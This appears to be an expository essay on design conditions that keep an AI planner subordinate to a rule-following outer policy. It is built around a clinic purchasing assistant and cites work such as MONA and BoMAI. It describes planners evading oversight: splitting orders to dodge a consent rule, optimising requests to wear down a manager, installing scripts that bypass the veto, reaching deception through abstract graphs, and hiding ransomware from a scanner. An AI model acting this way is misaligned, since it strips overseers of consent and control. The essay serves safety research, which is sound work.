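# Design conditions that keep an internal planner subordinate to the policy that calls it

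## What is an internal planner, and when is it subordinate?

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule for choosing a system's next action based on what the system observes. A planner is a process that searches through possible actions, predicts their results, and returns the ones that best achieve a stated outcome. In many systems, the policy handles the situation as a whole and calls the planner when it needs a way to achieve a particular outcome, much as an office manager uses routing software.

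Combining a policy with a planner matters for safety because the two can follow different standards. Rules such as "tell the truth" or "ask before spending" govern how a system pursues an outcome. A search for the best route to that outcome does not account for such rules unless someone builds them in, and a strong search can find routes that nobody thought to forbid. One response is to let a rule-following *outer policy* decide what the system does, and to confine the search to an *internal planner* that only makes proposals. Designers have five main ways to keep the planner in that role. They can limit its objective to the query it receives, restrict its world model, stop information passing between its calls, limit the strength of its search, and give the outer policy a veto.

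### A purchasing assistant

Suppose an assistant buys supplies for a clinic. Its outer policy has rules of conduct: it must get the manager's consent before any purchase above €5,000, it must not mislead suppliers, and it may order only what staff have requested. When gloves run low, the outer policy sends the planner a query, such as "find the cheapest way to have 400 boxes on the shelf by Friday". The planner compares suppliers, pack sizes and delivery dates and returns a proposal. The outer policy then places the order, asks the manager, or refuses. A *call* is one use of the planner, from query to proposal.

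Commercial assistants already have rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes an assistant that works through its own virtual computer and requests permission before taking consequential actions.

### What a planner does

To compare options, a planner needs a world model, which is a means of predicting what follows from each option. In a University of Alberta course on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, Machado defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. He defines planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. A world model can be written as a function, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, that maps the present state and an action to the next state. It need not be a neural network. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery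 in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that writes its model as a set of rules about business records. Each rule pairs a condition with the change that follows, as when a new quantity on an order line also changes the line's total. A purchasing planner could do much of its work with rules like these and some price lists.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program whose planner is a hand-written search that uses a learned world model. One function turns the observed board into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and a candidate move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. A third estimates, from any internal state, which moves look promising and how much reward lies ahead. The planner, a Monte Carlo tree search, uses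 these predictions to build a tree of imagined moves. Each search stops after a fixed number of simulations, which is 800 in chess, shogi and Go, and 50 in Atari games. It then returns a recommended probability for each move, proportional to how often it visited that move, and the program draws its move from these probabilities.

Engineers can identify MuZero's search, count its simulations and replace its model. But MuZero has no outer policy in the sense used here, because it plays the move its search recommends without checking that move against a separate standard of conduct.

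The planner and the policy are also not always clearly separate. After training, MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation, which effectively means choosing moves directly from the network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. Planning can also arise in a network that never had a search algorithm attached. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They decoded the network's internal activity to find where it was going to push each box, and they could steer its behavior by altering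 that activity. All five conditions are much harder to apply to a network like this because it has no separate planning module to restrict.

### One call, written as a function

For a planner that does sit in its own module, a call has a simple form:

$$p = \mathrm{Plan}(q;\ U, M, m, B), \qquad c = A(p)$$

Here $q$ is the query and $p$ the proposal. $U$ is the objective, a score for outcomes, and $M$ is the world model. The memory $m$ is whatever the planner brings in from earlier calls. $B$ is the search budget. The outer policy applies an acceptance rule $A$, and the result is the system's conduct $c$: either the proposal or a default action, such as asking the manager or buying nothing. Inside the call, an ideal planner returns the plan with the best predicted score among those it has examined:

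$$p = \arg\max_{x \in S_B(q,m)} \mathbb{E}_M\left[\,U \mid x, q, m\,\right]$$

where $S_B(q,m)$ is the set of plans that the budget allows it to reach. Each of the five conditions restricts one of the five parts.

| Part | In the purchasing assistant | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| $U$, objective | Cost of 400 boxes delivered by Friday | Query-scoped objective: nothing after the call has any value |
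| $M$, world model | Prices and delivery times, and perhaps how the manager reacts to requests | Restricted world model: some facts or some kinds of prediction are missing |
| $m$, memory | Notes on earlier orders and on which proposals went through | Information firewall: nothing crosses between calls except through an approved channel |
| $B$, budget | Number of supplier and pack-size combinations examined | Search budget: a cap on breadth, depth or computing time |
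| $A$, acceptance rule | The €5,000 rule and the other rules of conduct | Veto: the outer policy can refuse and fall back on a default |

Restricting one part of a planner can leave the others unrestricted. MuZero's search looks only a limited number of moves ahead, but the value estimate at the end of each imagined line covers all the discounted reward expected after it, so cutting $B$ would not shorten the reach of $U$. Similarly, wiping the planner's notes after every call would not remove all memory of past searches. Training fits MuZero's network to the results of those searches, so what one search finds can still shape later ones through the network's weights.

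### Valuing outcomes and valuing conduct

Suppose the cheapest quote for the gloves is €5,800, so the outer policy has to ask the manager. But two €2,900 orders placed an hour apart would buy the same gloves for the same total. Either way, the clinic ends up with 400 boxes and €5,800 less. A score based only on the final state is the same for both plans, and if waiting for the manager risks missing the Friday deadline, the split order scores higher. Only a standard that covers the steps taken can distinguish the two plans.

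In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from other preferences. A preference over future states ranks courses of action by the state of the world when they finish, or long afterward. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. His example is the idea that humans will remain in control. No ranking of final states captures it, because a plan that disempowers people now and restores them much later also ends with people in control.

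Byrnes sketches a single planner that scores each plan on outcome and conduct and combines the scores. In a design with an outer policy, the planner ranks outcomes and the outer policy evaluates conduct. This design depends heavily on $A$. A rule that checks the €5,000 limit order by order would approve both €2,900 orders, even though they total €5,800.

One reader replied to Byrnes that whether a machine can be switched off depends on what *would* happen if someone tried, and that no single course of events can establish it. The same is true of whether a planner is subordinate to the policy that calls it.

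### A test of subordination

An internal planner is subordinate when the outer policy's standards determine the system's conduct, whatever the planner was searching for. A month of glove orders without problems cannot establish this, because a planner with wider aims would make the same proposals as long as they served both those aims and the query. We can test for subordination by holding the query and the outer policy's standards fixed, changing what the planner would gain outside the query, and checking whether the system's conduct changes.

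The test is borrowed from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it does not adapt when the pipe gets wider. The paper also gives the example of a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, the two figures swap. If a mouse that has learned of this change now goes left, the cheese was the reason it went right before.

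Suppose the clinic can place a smaller order for €4,100 with one supplier or €4,300 with another. Both are below the limit, no rule favours either supplier, and the planner proposes the cheaper one. Suppose the planner's world model then also includes the fact that the more expensive supplier gives new customers a discount on every later order. A planner that optimizes only for the current query would still make the same proposal. If the proposal switches and the outer policy accepts it, something outside the query has determined the clinic's choice.

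The test measures what conduct depends on, so its result is the same even though the clinic might be delighted with the discount. If the clinic does care about later discounts, the outer policy can include them in the query. If the discount were instead a contract under which goods ship without anyone's consent, the same dependence would start to look like a way control could pass to the planner.

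Let $g$ be the payoffs available outside the query. The planner is subordinate if conduct is the same, $c(g) = c(g')$, for every pair $g, g'$ that the outer policy's standards treat alike, or, when chance plays a part, if the distribution of conduct is the same. This condition constrains conduct but not the planner's proposals $p$, so a planner whose proposals drift can still be subordinate if the outer policy catches the drift every time.

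The system also needs a chance to adapt before the tester reads the result. Kenton and colleagues describe a heater rewired so that it cools. The thermostat behaves as before, although its designers would have built a different one had they known about the rewiring. Most trained policies are like the thermostat because their weights stop changing when training ends. A tester can edit the objective or world model of a hand-written search and run the call again. But if the planning is learned, the tester may have to make the change before training, in which case the test evaluates the training process as well as the finished network.

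### Good behaviour and absent incentives

Even then, a planner can pass for a poor reason. There may have been something to gain outside the query that its training never led it to seek. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define terms for this. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would come to perform the behaviour, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from one that would not. It is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour.

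A change in training method can lead learners to exploit an incentive they would otherwise ignore. In one experiment by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable next time, and so easier to predict. Learners under ordinary gradient training did not exploit this effect. The researchers then added an outer loop that trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. With that loop, learners could end up exploiting the effect heavily, even though the task and the measure of error had not changed. A planner's good behavior under one training method is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

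It is better if the incentive is absent, and sometimes one can show this from the structure of the system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a system as a diagram of causes running from a decision $D$ to a utility $U$. They say that there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and given what the agent observes,

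$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ alone responded as though the decision had been $d$. In plainer terms, influence over $X$ is a means to a higher score. They proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to $U$.

Let $X$ be the manager's willingness to approve. If the planner's score depends on the order going through, a path runs from the proposal through $X$ to the score, and the planner may have an incentive to influence $X$. If the score depends only on the listed price and delivery date, there is no such path, and a stronger search does not create one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that the same kind of path is necessary for intention, meaning the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. *MONA* (2025) argues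 that an agent trained to optimise its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, based on how useful the overseer judges each action will be, has no reason to learn opaque long-range strategies, because they would earn it neither reward nor approval.

These results depend on someone drawing the diagram correctly, and they don't cover harm that serves no purpose for the agent. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) stress that having no incentive to influence something is different from trying not to influence it, and that an agent without the incentive may still affect it systematically as a side effect. They argue that removing the incentive is enough only where the thing is *stable*, meaning that undirected actions are unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used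 as a mallet.

A planner with no stake in a busy manager's judgement could still propose dozens of slightly cheaper orders that each need consent, until the manager approves them unread. This planner passes the test of subordination, because its proposals depend only on the query. The outer policy has to prevent the harm, so it needs its own standard for how often to ask for consent.

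## How could a planner come to direct the policy that calls it?

The clinic manager who stops reading requests loses control through a side effect, since the planner's score doesn't depend on wearing anyone down. A planner can also come to direct what the system does through ordinary search. Among all the ways of obeying a rule, it can pick the one that best serves the outcome in the query. It can return a proposal that escapes the outer policy's control once accepted, or combine permitted steps into the result a rule was meant to prevent. The planner needs no aim beyond the current query to do any of this. Training can also gradually move decisions from the outer policy to the planner.

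### Obeying the rule in the most useful way

Suppose the clinic's planner drafts the request for consent as well as the order, and its score depends on the order going through. It can ask in a thousand ways, varying the wording, the hour and how prominently it mentions the glove shortage. All thousand obey the €5,000 rule. For a given order, the expected score of a request $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid x] = P(\text{yes} \mid x)\,v + \bigl(1 - P(\text{yes} \mid x)\bigr)\,v_0$$

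where $v$ is the score if the order goes through and $v_0$ the lower score if it doesn't. The best request is therefore the one most likely to get a yes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average request has a 50% chance of success, and that wording and timing shift this chance roughly along a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The best of ten requests would then succeed about 65% of the time, and the best of a thousand about 82%. If the planner can reach 82% for good and bad orders alike, the manager's approval doesn't indicate whether an order is good.

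One commentator on AI safety expects advanced agents to have a mixture of outcome goals, such as increasing a bank balance, and rules, such as checking with the owner before a big purchase. The commentator concluded from cases like this that the parts of the agent that pursue outcomes will find ways around the rules. For example, a superhumanly persuasive assistant would always ask permission, but in whatever way got the result it was after. The commentator saw two ways to avoid this. The agent could be sincerely indifferent between hearing yes and hearing no, or it could have serving the person's interests as an active goal, in which case someone would have to specify those interests well enough.

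Almost three years later the same commentator backed away from the original argument, which had assumed that a rule must be either static and stupid or another goal to maximise. An agent can instead use its own intelligence to judge whether a new plan breaks the spirit of a rule, much as people can be committed to honesty without arranging the world to maximise their own honesty. At the clinic, the outer policy could check whether the manager would still be happy with the request after seeing the 999 versions that the planner rejected.

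The retreat left some problems unsolved. It is unclear what deferring to someone would mean for a system that can choose which answer it will get. The agent's sense of honesty may also have blind spots, so that a plan any bystander would call outrageous looks fine to the agent. If such plans score better than honest ones, a strong search will return them often. Another reader objected that judging the spirit of a rule means understanding why the rule exists, which again requires reasoning about consequences. That seems right, but the objection is less serious than it first appears, because the outer policy can reason about whether the manager stays in charge without having any stake in whether the gloves arrive.

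A restricted world model is the most direct defence here, because a planner that cannot predict the manager's reactions cannot distinguish persuasive requests from unpersuasive ones. A query-scoped objective helps only if the query keeps approval out of the score, since getting this order approved falls within the current call. A smaller search budget has a limited effect. In the example above, cutting the search from a thousand requests to ten removes 99% of the search but only about half of the gain in persuasion.

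### Plans that are dangerous whoever carries them out

Even a planner with no influence over the manager can return a plan that does harm when someone follows it. In a written debate in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to select those plans. He argued that if a machine designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

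Yudkowsky suggested picturing the planner as a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever output will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or motives, but its outputs are still dangerous because some of those that lead to the most paperclips also kill the people standing next to it.

Ngo then narrowed the suggestion to a planner that receives a description of a situation it is not in and returns a plan that would work there. He suggested that this differs from a system pursuing goals in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that one could coherently describe such a planner and that it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But training on hypothetical problems might not produce a planner whose goals concern only hypothetical problems. A plan that would harm its readers in the hypothetical case might also harm them in reality. And anyone can give the planner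 the real world as its hypothetical, as the clinic's outer policy does with every query.

Ngo also asked whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan, for instance by letting it output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. On short plans, he said he could easily write a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which would be perfectly safe because that plan takes no work to come up with. In his view, the danger depends on how hard a plan is to find. A speaker in the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, although people look for it in the AI that makes the decisions.

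Chess programs are a counterexample to the broadest form of this claim, because they find moves that no human could find and harm nobody. The usual reply is that a chess program searches only board positions, where its goal is easy to state exactly and its plans cannot affect anything else. This reply supports the use of restricted world models. A planner that knows only prices, pack sizes and delivery dates is much more like a chess program than a designer of nanomachines.

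Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky returned to plan-only systems that November. Shah accepted that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences. But he argued that a system would need to be more intelligent to cause a catastrophe if humans carried out its plans, because a plan would have to be complicated enough that the people following it didn't notice where it led. Yudkowsky answered that having humans carry out a plan powerful enough to save the world doesn't make it significantly safer, and that a system whose plans are too weak to matter is equivalent to a rock. They were arguing about plans that would decide humanity's future. Shah's argument is the stronger one for a list of glove suppliers, which a clerk can check in ten minutes, but human execution offers less protection as plans become harder to understand.

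The pseudonymous writer Veedrac makes the case through a story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). The system in the story has most of the limits a cautious designer would ask for. It is a text-prediction model with no goals of its own and no memory between calls, and each call allows roughly ten seconds' worth of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model returns a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

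The owner reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if it had run. It might have crashed or placed an annoying number of orders. Or one of the calls might have detected that the calls were badly coordinated and output code to pass information between them. In this scenario, later programs keep a database of results and shut down rival copies. No single call has a long-term aim, but the programs around the model persist and accumulate. When the owner forbids the model to call itself, the model's answer is to get another model and have that one write the script.

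Suppose a clinic's outer policy calls the planner to find the cheapest way to keep gloves in stock all year. The planner proposes a small program that checks the shelves every hour, calls the planner, and places whatever order it returns. Installing the program costs nothing and breaks no purchasing rule. If the outer policy accepts, later orders no longer pass through it. A query-scoped objective doesn't block this, because the program serves the query well. An information firewall between calls doesn't block it either, because the program can keep its own records. The remaining safeguards are the outer policy's veto, which works if the policy understands what it is accepting, and a world model that doesn't include software among the available means.

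One critic complained that Veedrac had started from an intuition, built elaborate explanations around it and then presented it as an argument. The same critic said that, on any reasonable definitions, the claim that agency is independent of optimisation power is clearly false. The complaint has some force, because nearly all the danger in the story arises after the script starts running, when the system has acquired a goal, a memory and the ability to act repeatedly, and so has become an agent. Veedrac concedes that the structure of scripts could count as an agent. The story still supports the narrower claim that limits on a planner do not automatically apply to the things it proposes to build, which is enough to cause trouble for the clinic.

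### Harmless steps that add up

A designer might respond by training the planner itself to drop any line of thought that leads toward deceiving people. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, describes how this could fail. He imagines an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Training has given it internal mechanisms that shut down the beginnings of deceptive thinking. It ends up evading its operators anyway:

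1. The AI checks a long batch of instructions for possible problems and finds that longer batches have led to disproportionately longer delays. The delays occur because the operators are reading the instructions and deciding whether to discard them. But the developers kept the discarded batches out of the AI's memory, so it has no evidence that a rejection is harmless. Extrapolating from the delays, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that this batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
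2. It looks for a pattern in the delays. They grow with the novelty of the instructions and vary with the style of questions the operators ask that day. At this point its thoughts come too close to deception and the mechanisms cut them off.
3. A monitoring process sees only a stalled calculation. It applies a remedy that has worked elsewhere, and translates the problem into an abstract graph with a goal state, a format the AI uses for strategy games and network routing. The operators become nodes. Their tendency to check outputs carefully becomes a set of numbers on the connections.
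4. A brute-force search through the graph finds a solution: wait for a particular weekday, send a dozen or so much smaller requests, and then send the long one.

The mechanisms never fire on the graph because they learned to recognise deception in ordinary descriptions. Making them fire on graphs could damage the AI's ability to play games and route traffic. So8res calls this story unlikely and overly specific, and it is not evidence of how often such a thing would happen. He claims more generally that the usefulness of deceiving the operators is a fact about the world, so a system that gets better at discovering useful facts also gets more ways to discover this one.

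The clinic's planner could arrive at the split order from the previous section in the same way. Suppose its designers delete every mention of the manager from its world model but leave in the order history, which shows that orders above €5,000 take a day longer to go out. The planner treats this as a shipping delay, like one caused by a supplier's slow warehouse. It proposes two orders of €2,900 to meet the Friday deadline, without searching for a way to avoid the manager.

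One reader of the story suggested that evaluating whole plans would be a better safeguard than filtering thoughts. The system could then count "find something that works like deception without technically being deception" as a deceptive plan too. The reader compared this to a company with firm ethical rules, where an employee suggests redescribing a problem as a path through a set of nodes and committing in advance to hire contractors for whatever path a search finds. A colleague objects that this is just a way around the rules, and that they shouldn't do it unless they can check the path for violations.

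Other readers doubted that an evaluator could work this way. They argued that the same search finds deceptive strategies and learns biology, so an evaluator strict enough to stop the translated plan would also block much of the useful thinking. They added that an evaluator would need the system's full intelligence to keep up with it, and that building one might be as hard as giving the system the right values. The reader who had proposed the evaluator admitted to being unsure, but still thought an aversion to deceit might be simple enough to instil through careful, early training.

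An outer policy has an advantage over the mechanisms in the story because it doesn't have to recognise every form a forbidden thought might take. It can examine the finished proposal in ordinary terms, such as what the clinic would buy, when, and who would see the order first. A rule that adds up a week's spending on gloves catches the split order however the planner found it. A proposal that depends on sending a dozen small requests first is harder to catch, because the outer policy has to look across several calls.

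Designers would normally rely on the restricted world model here, but the story shows that removing facts about people is not enough if traces of their behaviour remain in the data. An information firewall could remove more of those traces by hiding from the planner what happened to earlier proposals. Yudkowsky had raised the corresponding problem in his conversation with Ngo, about systems that can attend only to a limited period of the past. Such a limit fails if anything within that period leaks information about earlier events.

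### Training that favours the planner

All of these cases assume a fixed outer policy. If training continues to adjust it, the planner can gain influence without any single call going wrong. Scott Alexander's essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how this could happen. Training first gives a system something like instincts, and a planning module later develops on top of them. At first the module does worse than the instincts at most things, so the system learns to use it sparingly. As the module improves, training should teach the system to rely on it more.

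Alexander writes about weakness of will in people and perhaps in future AIs, and he doesn't claim to know how accurate his account is even for people. He expects a period in which an AI's planner sometimes fails to override its instincts. But if the AI's rules of conduct are among those instincts, the rules will stop constraining the planner when that period ends.

A small model shows what drives the change. Suppose that, for large orders, the outer policy follows the planner's proposal without asking the manager with probability $w = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and otherwise asks. Let $R_p$ be the average reward when it follows the planner and $R_a$ the average reward when it asks. Then

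$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{d\theta} = w(1-w)\,(R_p - R_a)$$

Training on reward raises $\theta$, and with it $w$, whenever $R_p$ is larger than $R_a$. $R_p$ is probably larger if the clinic rewards the assistant for money saved and shelves filled on time, because asking takes a day and sometimes ends in refusal. The equation does not include the rule.

The clinic can add a penalty $\lambda$ for every unapproved purchase it discovers. If it discovers a fraction $d$ of them, the difference in the equation becomes $R_p - d\lambda - R_a$. Suppose skipping the request is worth €40 on average and the penalty is €400. Training then discourages the kinds of breach that the clinic discovers more than 10% of the time and still encourages the rest.

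Readers have predicted much the same of Byrnes's planner that also scores conduct. One wrote that if developers install fixed rules and also train for results, the system has a continual incentive to learn to get around the rules. The commentator who retreated on asking permission still saw this as perhaps the biggest worry. A model trained continually on the profits of 100,000 businesses would probably become more ruthless, though it might not *seem* more ruthless, since the training wouldn't select for seeming so. Commercial pressure to move fast would make careful training less likely. Nobody has tested these forecasts at anything like that scale.

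Sometimes, though, following a rule leads to better results. A pupil who wants only the highest possible grades may cheat, get caught and finish with worse grades than a pupil who also wants to avoid cheating. In the equation, $d\lambda$ is large in this case. Training on results can preserve rules while the planner is too weak to break them without getting caught. A better planner lowers $d$, which reduces the advantage of following the rule.

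Blocking this process requires conditions that hold during training as well as during calls. A firewall between calls does not cover the network's weights, as with MuZero. A query-scoped objective has to govern the training signal too, as in MONA. A search budget can slow the process by keeping $R_p$ close to $R_a$. The veto holds if training cannot change it, for example because the consent rule is a line of ordinary code outside the network. But such a rule is static, so a planner can generate a thousand requests and use the best one to satisfy it.

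## Does an objective limited to one query keep the planner within its task?

An objective limited to one query would have rewarded the split order, the thousand drafts of a request and the program that checks the shelves, because each served the query at hand. Such an objective does remove the planner's chance to gain something after the call ends.

In the earlier choice between suppliers at €4,100 and €4,300, suppose the second takes €50 off each of the next twenty orders. The first supplier saves €200 on this order, but the second saves €800 over all twenty-one. A planner whose score covers the longer period would propose the second. Its score would also rise with anything that made the later orders more certain, such as a contract that the manager can't easily cancel. The contract wouldn't raise the score of a planner with a query-scoped objective.

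Researchers have worked out two versions of this limit in detail. One stops the reward before the system can affect the outside world. The other trains a system on each step separately and uses an overseer's judgement in place of later outcomes.

### A reward that stops when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). *Myopic* means the system optimises only immediate or near-term reward. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode consists of a fixed number of these exchanges. The room blocks every known way for information to leave. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before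 the door moves, and any remaining exchanges receive zero reward.

At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI takes the world model it considers most probable, $\hat\nu$, and chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward for that episode:

$$V^{\pi}_{\hat\nu} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{i,j}\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of exchanges and $r_{i,j}$ is the reward after exchange $j$. The sum contains no rewards from later episodes.

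BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then, every reward in the sum is final, so nothing BoMAI causes outside can raise it. In the causal diagrams described earlier, no directed path runs from an action, through the outside world, to a reward that counts. An ordinary reward-maximising agent might do best by taking control of whatever delivers its reward, but Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would gain nothing from that kind of power, even if it saw exactly how to get it. The operator is there to score tasks that need a human judge, such as constructing a good argument, rather than to act as a guard.

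To copy this design, the clinic's manager would have to score a purchasing plan before anyone placed the order. If the manager instead waited until Friday and scored the planner on the boxes on the shelf, the planner could gain from anything that happened in the meantime, including a staff member skipping a check. The query is the same in both cases, but the plan's effects can change only the second score. The drawback of scoring early is that the manager has to score a prediction instead of a result.

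### What the system believes about its reward

The causal argument describes the real room, but BoMAI acts on a world model that it has to learn. Cohen and colleagues point out one way this model could differ from the real room. The operator enters a reward, and the computer stores it in memory. One possible world model defines the reward as the number the operator enters, and another defines it as the number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen. If BoMAI used the second model, it might expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting a process, after he leaves, that changes the stored number.

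More data of the same kind can't settle the matter, so Cohen and colleagues settle it through BoMAI's starting assumptions. They represent each world model as a program with only $\ell$ cells of working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. They multiply the model's prior probability by $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode can leave its calculations about that world until after the episode, when its memory is unlimited. A program in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode, so it should need more cells.

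Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first model needs 100 cells and the tampering model needs 110. Before the penalty, the tampering model is a thousand times more probable because its program is shorter. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty for the ten extra cells lowers its relative probability by a factor of 1,024, so the two models become about equally probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers it by a factor of ten billion, so the first model becomes ten million times more probable. This example illustrates why the formal result concerns very small values of $\beta$.

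Cohen and colleagues define a world model as *benign*, roughly, if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the episode's own actions caused. Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\left[\exists\, i_0\ \ \forall\, i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1$$

Designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models as close to one as they like by making the memory penalty strong enough. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers, that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

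The argument depends most on the second assumption, which has the least support. Cohen and colleagues offer evidence for a much broader claim, that modelling a larger system takes more memory. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This falls well short of showing that every accurate model of the wrong kind needs more memory than the right one.

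The theorem also leaves open how many episodes "eventually" takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that they expect BoMAI to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A companion theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some early episodes. But nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. BoMAI is best read as a demonstration that high ability and a lack of interest in outside power can go together in principle.

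Even then, an answer only has to convince the operator to earn a high reward. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal, since BoMAI gains nothing by defending what it said before. They take more seriously the possibility that BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. It would have no incentive to call off the threat afterward, because what happens outside doesn't affect its reward. Their main reply is that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could make the threat empty by doing nothing once he leaves. That works if the operator recognises the threat, but he has to discard the episode's answer.

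### Approval in place of later rewards

BoMAI can still plan across all the exchanges in an episode. *MONA*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a method that limits the objective to a single step and that engineers can use on present-day networks. It targets *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. A hack is multi-step if it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

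Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that, in each state $s_i$, picks the action with the best total of present and expected future reward:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T-i} \gamma^{k}\, r_{i+k}\right]\right)$$

Here $r_{i+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later, the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $T$ is the last step. MONA drops the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

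$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left( r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)\right)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. An action that prepares for something useful can still score well, but only if the overseer can see why the action is useful.

*MONA* gives the example of an agent that learns to make money by using a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware to people. A simple scanner on outgoing code would probably catch this. If ordinary training then penalises the agent whenever the scanner fires, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the ransomware still brings in money later. Under MONA, the agent gets no reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thinks that compression helps with the task, and this holds even if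 the overseer hasn't thought of ransomware.

An objective limited to one query keeps the planner within its task only if approval does not depend on what the action actually leads to. *MONA* ranks several ways of producing approval by how cautious they are. In the most cautious, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves from the new state. A looser method asks them to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. They can also delegate the prediction to a market or a research team, but that predictor may not share their aims. In the least cautious, an overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real environment and bases approval on the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. In the paper's loan experiment, reward hacking returned when approval came from playing out the rest of an episode.

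The main theorem in *MONA* applies the path criterion for instrumental control incentives. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from the present action through later states to later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. It has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because in MONA's diagram the later rewards are not part of the utility and no path leads from later states or rewards to the utility.

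A short-sighted agent with no incentive to set up a long hack may still do so by accident, if the first part happens to be rewarded on its own, and then exploit it. A planner that picks the cheapest order each morning could produce a week of orders just below €5,000 while considering only one day at a time. The researchers consider such accidents far less dangerous than a search for hacks, and they do differ, since the planner has no incentive to repair the pattern when the manager disrupts it. But the researchers also warn that performance varies irregularly with the planning horizon. In a small example they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

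### An agent that writes its own tests

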